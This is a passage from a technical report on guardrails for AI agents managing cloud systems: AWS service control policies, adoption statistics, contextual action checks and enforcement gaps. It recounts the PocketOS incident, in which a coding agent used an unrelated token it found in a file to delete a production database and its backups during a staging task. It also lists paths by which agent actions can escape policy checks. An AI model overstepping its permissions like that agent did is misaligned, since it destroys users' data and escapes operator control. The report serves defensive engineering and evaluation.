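The retailer should instruct its agents to stop after an explicit deny instead of trying another role, tool or route. A model may ignore that instruction, so the software that runs the agent's tools should enforce it. The software can look for the words "explicit deny" in an error, pause the session and send the full message to an engineer. It can still retry after a temporary fault such as a timeout, but a request that a policy forbids will be denied again.

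## What has been measured, and what fixed rules cannot judge

A trial in a test OU can show that an SCP blocks the deletion of orders-db. There is little evidence on how many companies have such a rule or whether agents do less damage where one exists, and a trial can't answer either question.

### How many companies have these guardrails

The most recent adoption figures come from Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which examined the cloud settings of thousands of organizations. In September 2026, 96 percent used AWS Organizations, which provides the account structure that SCPs need.

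Datadog did not publish how many of them use SCPs in general. It measured data perimeters, which are rules that accept requests only from trusted accounts or networks:

| How organizations enforce a data perimeter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | 40% | 55% |
| S3 bucket policies | 33% | 47% |
| Policies on private network endpoints | 13% | 19% |
| SCPs | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| RCPs | 0.1% | 0.4% |

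For the fourth row, Datadog counted an SCP only if it contained one of 15 conditions about accounts, organizations or networks, so the 2.3 percent is not the share of companies with any SCP. The retailer's rule against deleting production databases wouldn't count, because it checks a tag and a role.

The sample also consists of Datadog's customers. Companies that pay for monitoring may manage their accounts more carefully than most.

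Two other findings matter more for agents. Fourteen percent of organizations, up from 9 percent in 2025, run virtual machines in their management account, where SCPs don't apply. And 30 percent of IAM users have an access key more than three years old, the kind of credential an agent may find on a disk.

Datadog reported that 86 percent of companies used multiple accounts within an AWS organization in 2025. KBI.Media's *Datadog's 2025 State of Cloud Security Report Reveals Increased Data Perimeters Adoption* (2025) adds that 70 percent had all their accounts in an organization. The other 30 percent had at least some accounts that an organization's SCPs could not apply to. These figures don't measure the same thing as the 96 percent figure, so together they don't show a trend.

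### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations and payments. The case resembles the running example. Both the company's founder and its hosting provider, Railway, published accounts of it.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes an incident involving the coding tool Cursor, which was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in staging. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a disk. It looked for a credential and found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. The agent sent Railway's API a single volumeDelete request, which erased the database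 and its backups within nine seconds. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and rebuilt newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the request and the token. It differs from Crane's on two points:

- **Backups.** Crane wrote more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. It later did, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both sides confirm this. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site, and the deletion had made the customer's backups appear unavailable.
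- **Tokens.** Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, and says that a project token can be narrowed to one environment. Crane's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious.

Both may be partly right about tokens. The limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works but not which operations it permits. If Crane's domains belonged to production, a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the volume.

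Nobody has replayed the incident with other controls in place, so the following table is reasoning after the fact.

| Control | Would it have helped? | Did Railway offer it at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | No. Cursor's rules and PocketOS's own rules were already in place | Not a platform control |
| A token that can only manage domains | Yes, because Railway would have refused volumeDelete | Apparently not, although third-party apps could request narrower permissions |
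| An organization-wide rule against deleting production volumes | Yes, if it covered administrators | No. Railway's workspace Guardrails covered two network settings, and only for non-administrators |
| A lock on the volume | Yes, if the token couldn't remove it | Neither account mentions one |
| A separate workspace for production | No, because an account token works in every workspace its owner belongs to | Yes |
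| Delayed deletion | It would have kept the data recoverable | In the dashboard, but not for this API request |

Railway has since closed the last gap. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announces that volumes deleted through the API remain recoverable for 48 hours. This delay isn't a guardrail in the sense used here because it doesn't block any action, but it protects even customers who never wrote a rule.

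As in the Kiro case at Amazon, the credential allowed more than anyone had intended. On AWS, the retailer's SCP would have blocked an equivalent request from any non-exempt role in the shop account. A rule that applied only to requests through an MCP server would not have stopped the agent, because it called the API directly with curl, a common command-line program.

### The experiment nobody has reported

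None of the studies discussed here is a controlled test of an SCP. Such a test would give the same agents the same cloud repairs with and without the SCP, then count both the harmful deletions and the repairs that failed because of the rule. Incident reports can't fill the gap, because companies rarely write about deletions that a policy blocked.

*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often four agents succeeded at creating, changing and monitoring virtual machines on Azure, and how many steps they took. The setting is close to the one this report covers, but the study didn't test guardrails, and its GPT-4-era models are far behind current ones. One task still shows that a guardrail test would have to measure whether rules block legitimate changes. To convert a machine to a cheaper type, an agent had to save the machine's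 image, destroy the machine and create a new one, which a rule against deleting machines would have prevented.

*Five Questions, Five Drills* (Wiggers, 2026) tests platform limits more directly. Wiggers deployed a small agent on Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, and ran five drills on what it could access, what it could influence, where data could go, whether its actions could be reconstructed, and whether its costs could be controlled. Each check ends in a pass, a fail or a gap, and a label names what enforces the limit. This is a useful pattern for a company's own tests, but it is one practitioner's demonstration with one agent.

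### Whether this deletion is the right one

Even a perfect test of the SCP would show only that it blocks the requests it was written to block. Suppose the retailer has moved all its orders to a new database, checked the copy and decided to retire orders-db. A policy can distinguish that deletion from the confused agent's by role or tag, but it can't check whether the migration is complete.

A fixed rule can also allow a harmful action. The SCP lets the agent delete the staging copy at any time, even while another engineer is using it to reproduce a payment fault, and nothing in the request shows that the copy is in use.

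An experienced engineer would ask whether anyone is still connected, whether a recent backup has been restored successfully, and which ticket calls for the deletion. The request doesn't contain these answers, and some of them change from minute to minute. Several recent designs are meant to factor such information into the decision before an action runs.

### Certificates for individual actions

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, propose that an agent hold no cloud credentials at all. It can only propose an action, which then goes through these steps:

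1. Software turns the proposal into a contract, a structured record of the target, the conditions that must hold before and after, and the way to undo the change.
2. It gathers evidence, such as monitoring data, current settings and the incident ticket, and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the evidence does.
3. It scores the possible consequences.
4. The score and the company's policy determine the checks. A minor action needs only an automatic policy check. A serious one needs votes from independent validators, which can be AI models, and signatures from people. Some actions are prohibited outright.
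5. If the checks succeed, the system signs a certificate for that contract, that evidence and a limited period.
6. A broker, the only program with credentials, verifies the certificate and compares the live system with the evidence. If too much has changed, it refuses. Otherwise it carries out the action.

The score is a weighted sum:

```
score = α × blast radius + β × added privileges + γ × data sensitivity
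        + δ × irreversibility + η × uncertainty
```

Engineers set the weights by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with experts' judgments.

In the orders-db case, the second step could expose the agent's mistake, because the ticket is about staging but the monitoring data shows customers placing orders. In the planned retirement, the last step could detect an old program that reconnected to the database after the approval.

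He and Yu tested a prototype with 500 contracts that three engineers had labeled with the correct decision. They ran the set five times, for 2,500 attempts:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Typical time for a policy check alone | 1.84 milliseconds |
| Typical time with three validators | 185 milliseconds |
| Agreement with the experts on which checks an action needs | 96.8% |
| Reduction in human approvals, compared with sending everything to a person | 68.2% |
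| Unsafe actions admitted | 0.4% |

If the last rate covers all attempts, the system admitted about ten unsafe actions. All the tests ran on one workstation, with simulated cloud services and recorded or synthetic evidence. The paper lists static permissions among its baselines but reports no unsafe-admission rate for them, so the results don't show whether the design is safer than a well-written SCP.

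The design also needs a fixed rule, because its guarantees assume that the cloud accepts changes only from the broker. On AWS, the retailer could enforce this with an SCP that denies production changes to every role except the broker's. He and Yu give deleting databases as an example of an action an agent might be prohibited from taking, however good its evidence.

### Policy at the tool boundary

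A less elaborate approach puts a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes one that examines both the agent's request and the tool's reply. It can permit a request, deny it or hold it for an outside decision. It can also narrow a query before sending it on, and remove secrets from the reply before the agent reads it. The data's owner sets the maximum access, and a second policy for each agent can only reduce it, much as a permission boundary caps a role.

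For the staging repair, the checkpoint could hold any deletion request until an engineer confirms that nobody is using the copy. The engineer would have to make that judgment only for deletion requests.

Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two work-tracking systems. Some agents had only written instructions, and others also had the checkpoint. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent, if an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate was 57.6 percent with instructions alone and 0.2 percent with the checkpoint added. When clusters of trials were weighted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 27.7 to 54.9).

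With the checkpoint, agents also finished less of what users asked for, and fulfillment fell from 79.1 to 60.9 percent. But some of the work they completed without the checkpoint broke the rules. The share of trials in which an agent safely did useful, permitted work rose by 21.8 points according to one AI judge and 19.1 points according to another.

This is strong evidence that enforcement outside the model works better than instructions alone. It is weaker evidence that contextual checks work better than fixed rules, because many of the checkpoint's rules are themselves fixed. The evaluation also left out production write controls, lasting human approvals and limits on a series of actions, which are the most relevant to preventing an agent from deleting a database. Despite the checkpoint, four answers contained an exact protected value that the agent had worked out without receiving it.

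### Two systems at Microsoft

Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's agent for diagnosing and repairing cloud systems. Microsoft redesigned it after failures that did not involve clever attacks. Microsoft's *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* presents the new design as a compromise between having a human review every action and giving the agent standing credentials. The agent works freely inside an isolated environment, while controls outside that environment limit what it can reach. According to Microsoft, the agent receives authority for one task at a time and loses it when the task ends.

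A customer's settings still matter a great deal. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two permission levels. A Reader agent can diagnose problems but must ask for temporary permission to act, while a Privileged agent has standing contributor roles on the resource groups its owner selects. If the retailer chose Privileged and included the group that holds orders-db, it would recreate the original mistake. A Reader agent's temporary permission comes from the person who grants it, so an engineer with a very broad role could also give the agent too much access. A resource lock or deny assignment would still apply in both cases.

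Microsoft's *Network integration* recommends routing a production agent's traffic through the customer's own network, but by default the agent can reach any external destination.

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Microsoft system and reports production figures for it. The system controls access for more than 20 agents that help run a cloud provider's networks. Each request must pass five levels of rules, which cover the platform, the tool, the operation, the values the agent supplies and the circumstances. A rule at the last level might allow an operation only during an active incident and on at most ten devices. The system can therefore take context into account, although every rule is fixed.

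Agents there can read the core platform but can't change it. When an agent finds a repair, it requests a playbook, which is a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have reviewed and tested. The retailer could do the same with a playbook that rebuilds the staging copy and accepts no other target.

Over eight months, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorized changes. They detected 47 attempts to exceed permissions, all of which the system blocked. It also wrongly refused 0.3 percent of legitimate operations. If that rate applies to the 450 operations the agents perform each day, the system wrongly refuses one or two daily. The study had no comparison group, and agents without write access to the core platform would be expected to make few unauthorized changes there. It therefore shows that strict limits can be practical, but not how much harm they prevented.

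### Actions that never reach a check

A contextual check can only judge the requests it receives. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a tool server, a direct network connection or a job that runs later. They then work out which paths each type of control should check:

| Where the check runs | Paths it should always check, out of 15 |
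|---|---|
| A gateway for tool calls over the web | 1 |
| A gateway for all tool servers, with direct network connections blocked | 3 |
| The software that runs the agent | 5 |
| The operating system's kernel | 13 |

To test these predictions, Toyoda and colleagues replayed 15 scripted actions under each design, without a language model, and used a separate kernel sensor to record what happened. Combined checks in the agent's software and a gateway covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any policy check. The kernel-level product they tested also missed eight actions, including all seven tool calls, because it monitors only certain events. Five of the 15 actions, including those run through background processes and scheduled jobs, are expected to escape every combination of controls above the kernel.

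The scripted actions covered only four of the paths, so the rest of the table comes from analysis. A "checked" action can still be unsafe, because the policy may wrongly allow it.

The PocketOS agent's curl command made a direct network connection, which a gateway for tool calls would have missed unless the company had also blocked other network traffic. Toyoda and colleagues didn't test SCPs, but an SCP has the advantage that a request to delete orders-db has to reach AWS, where the policy applies, whichever path the agent takes. Only commands sent to the database itself avoid the policy.

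### Choosing between fixed and contextual checks

Fixed rules give the same answer to the same request in the same circumstances, so engineers can simulate a rule and sometimes prove what it blocks. They are also inexpensive, because AWS evaluates SCPs and the retailer doesn't have to run an extra program. Text the agent reads can't create an exception to an SCP, but a misleading log entry can sway an AI validator if it ends up in the evidence the validator reviews.

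Contextual checks can permit a deletion that a fixed rule would wrongly refuse and stop one that it would wrongly allow, but their errors are harder to predict. At 450 proposals a day, the 0.4 percent rate in He and Yu's test would mean about two unsafe actions daily. This is only an illustration, because their test contracts may have been riskier than ordinary work. The signing keys, broker and evidence sources also become new targets to protect.

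Whether a fixed rule or a live check is better depends on how often the action is legitimate and how much harm a mistake does. The retailer may retire a production database once a year. Wrongly refusing that request would delay an engineer by an hour, while wrongly approving one could lose every order, so a fixed Deny with a separate role for the rare exception is enough. Restarts, scaling and staging rebuilds happen many times a day, and mistakes are usually reversible. For these actions, a fixed rule either blocks useful work or permits nearly everything, so a check on who is using the system at that moment is worth the extra software.
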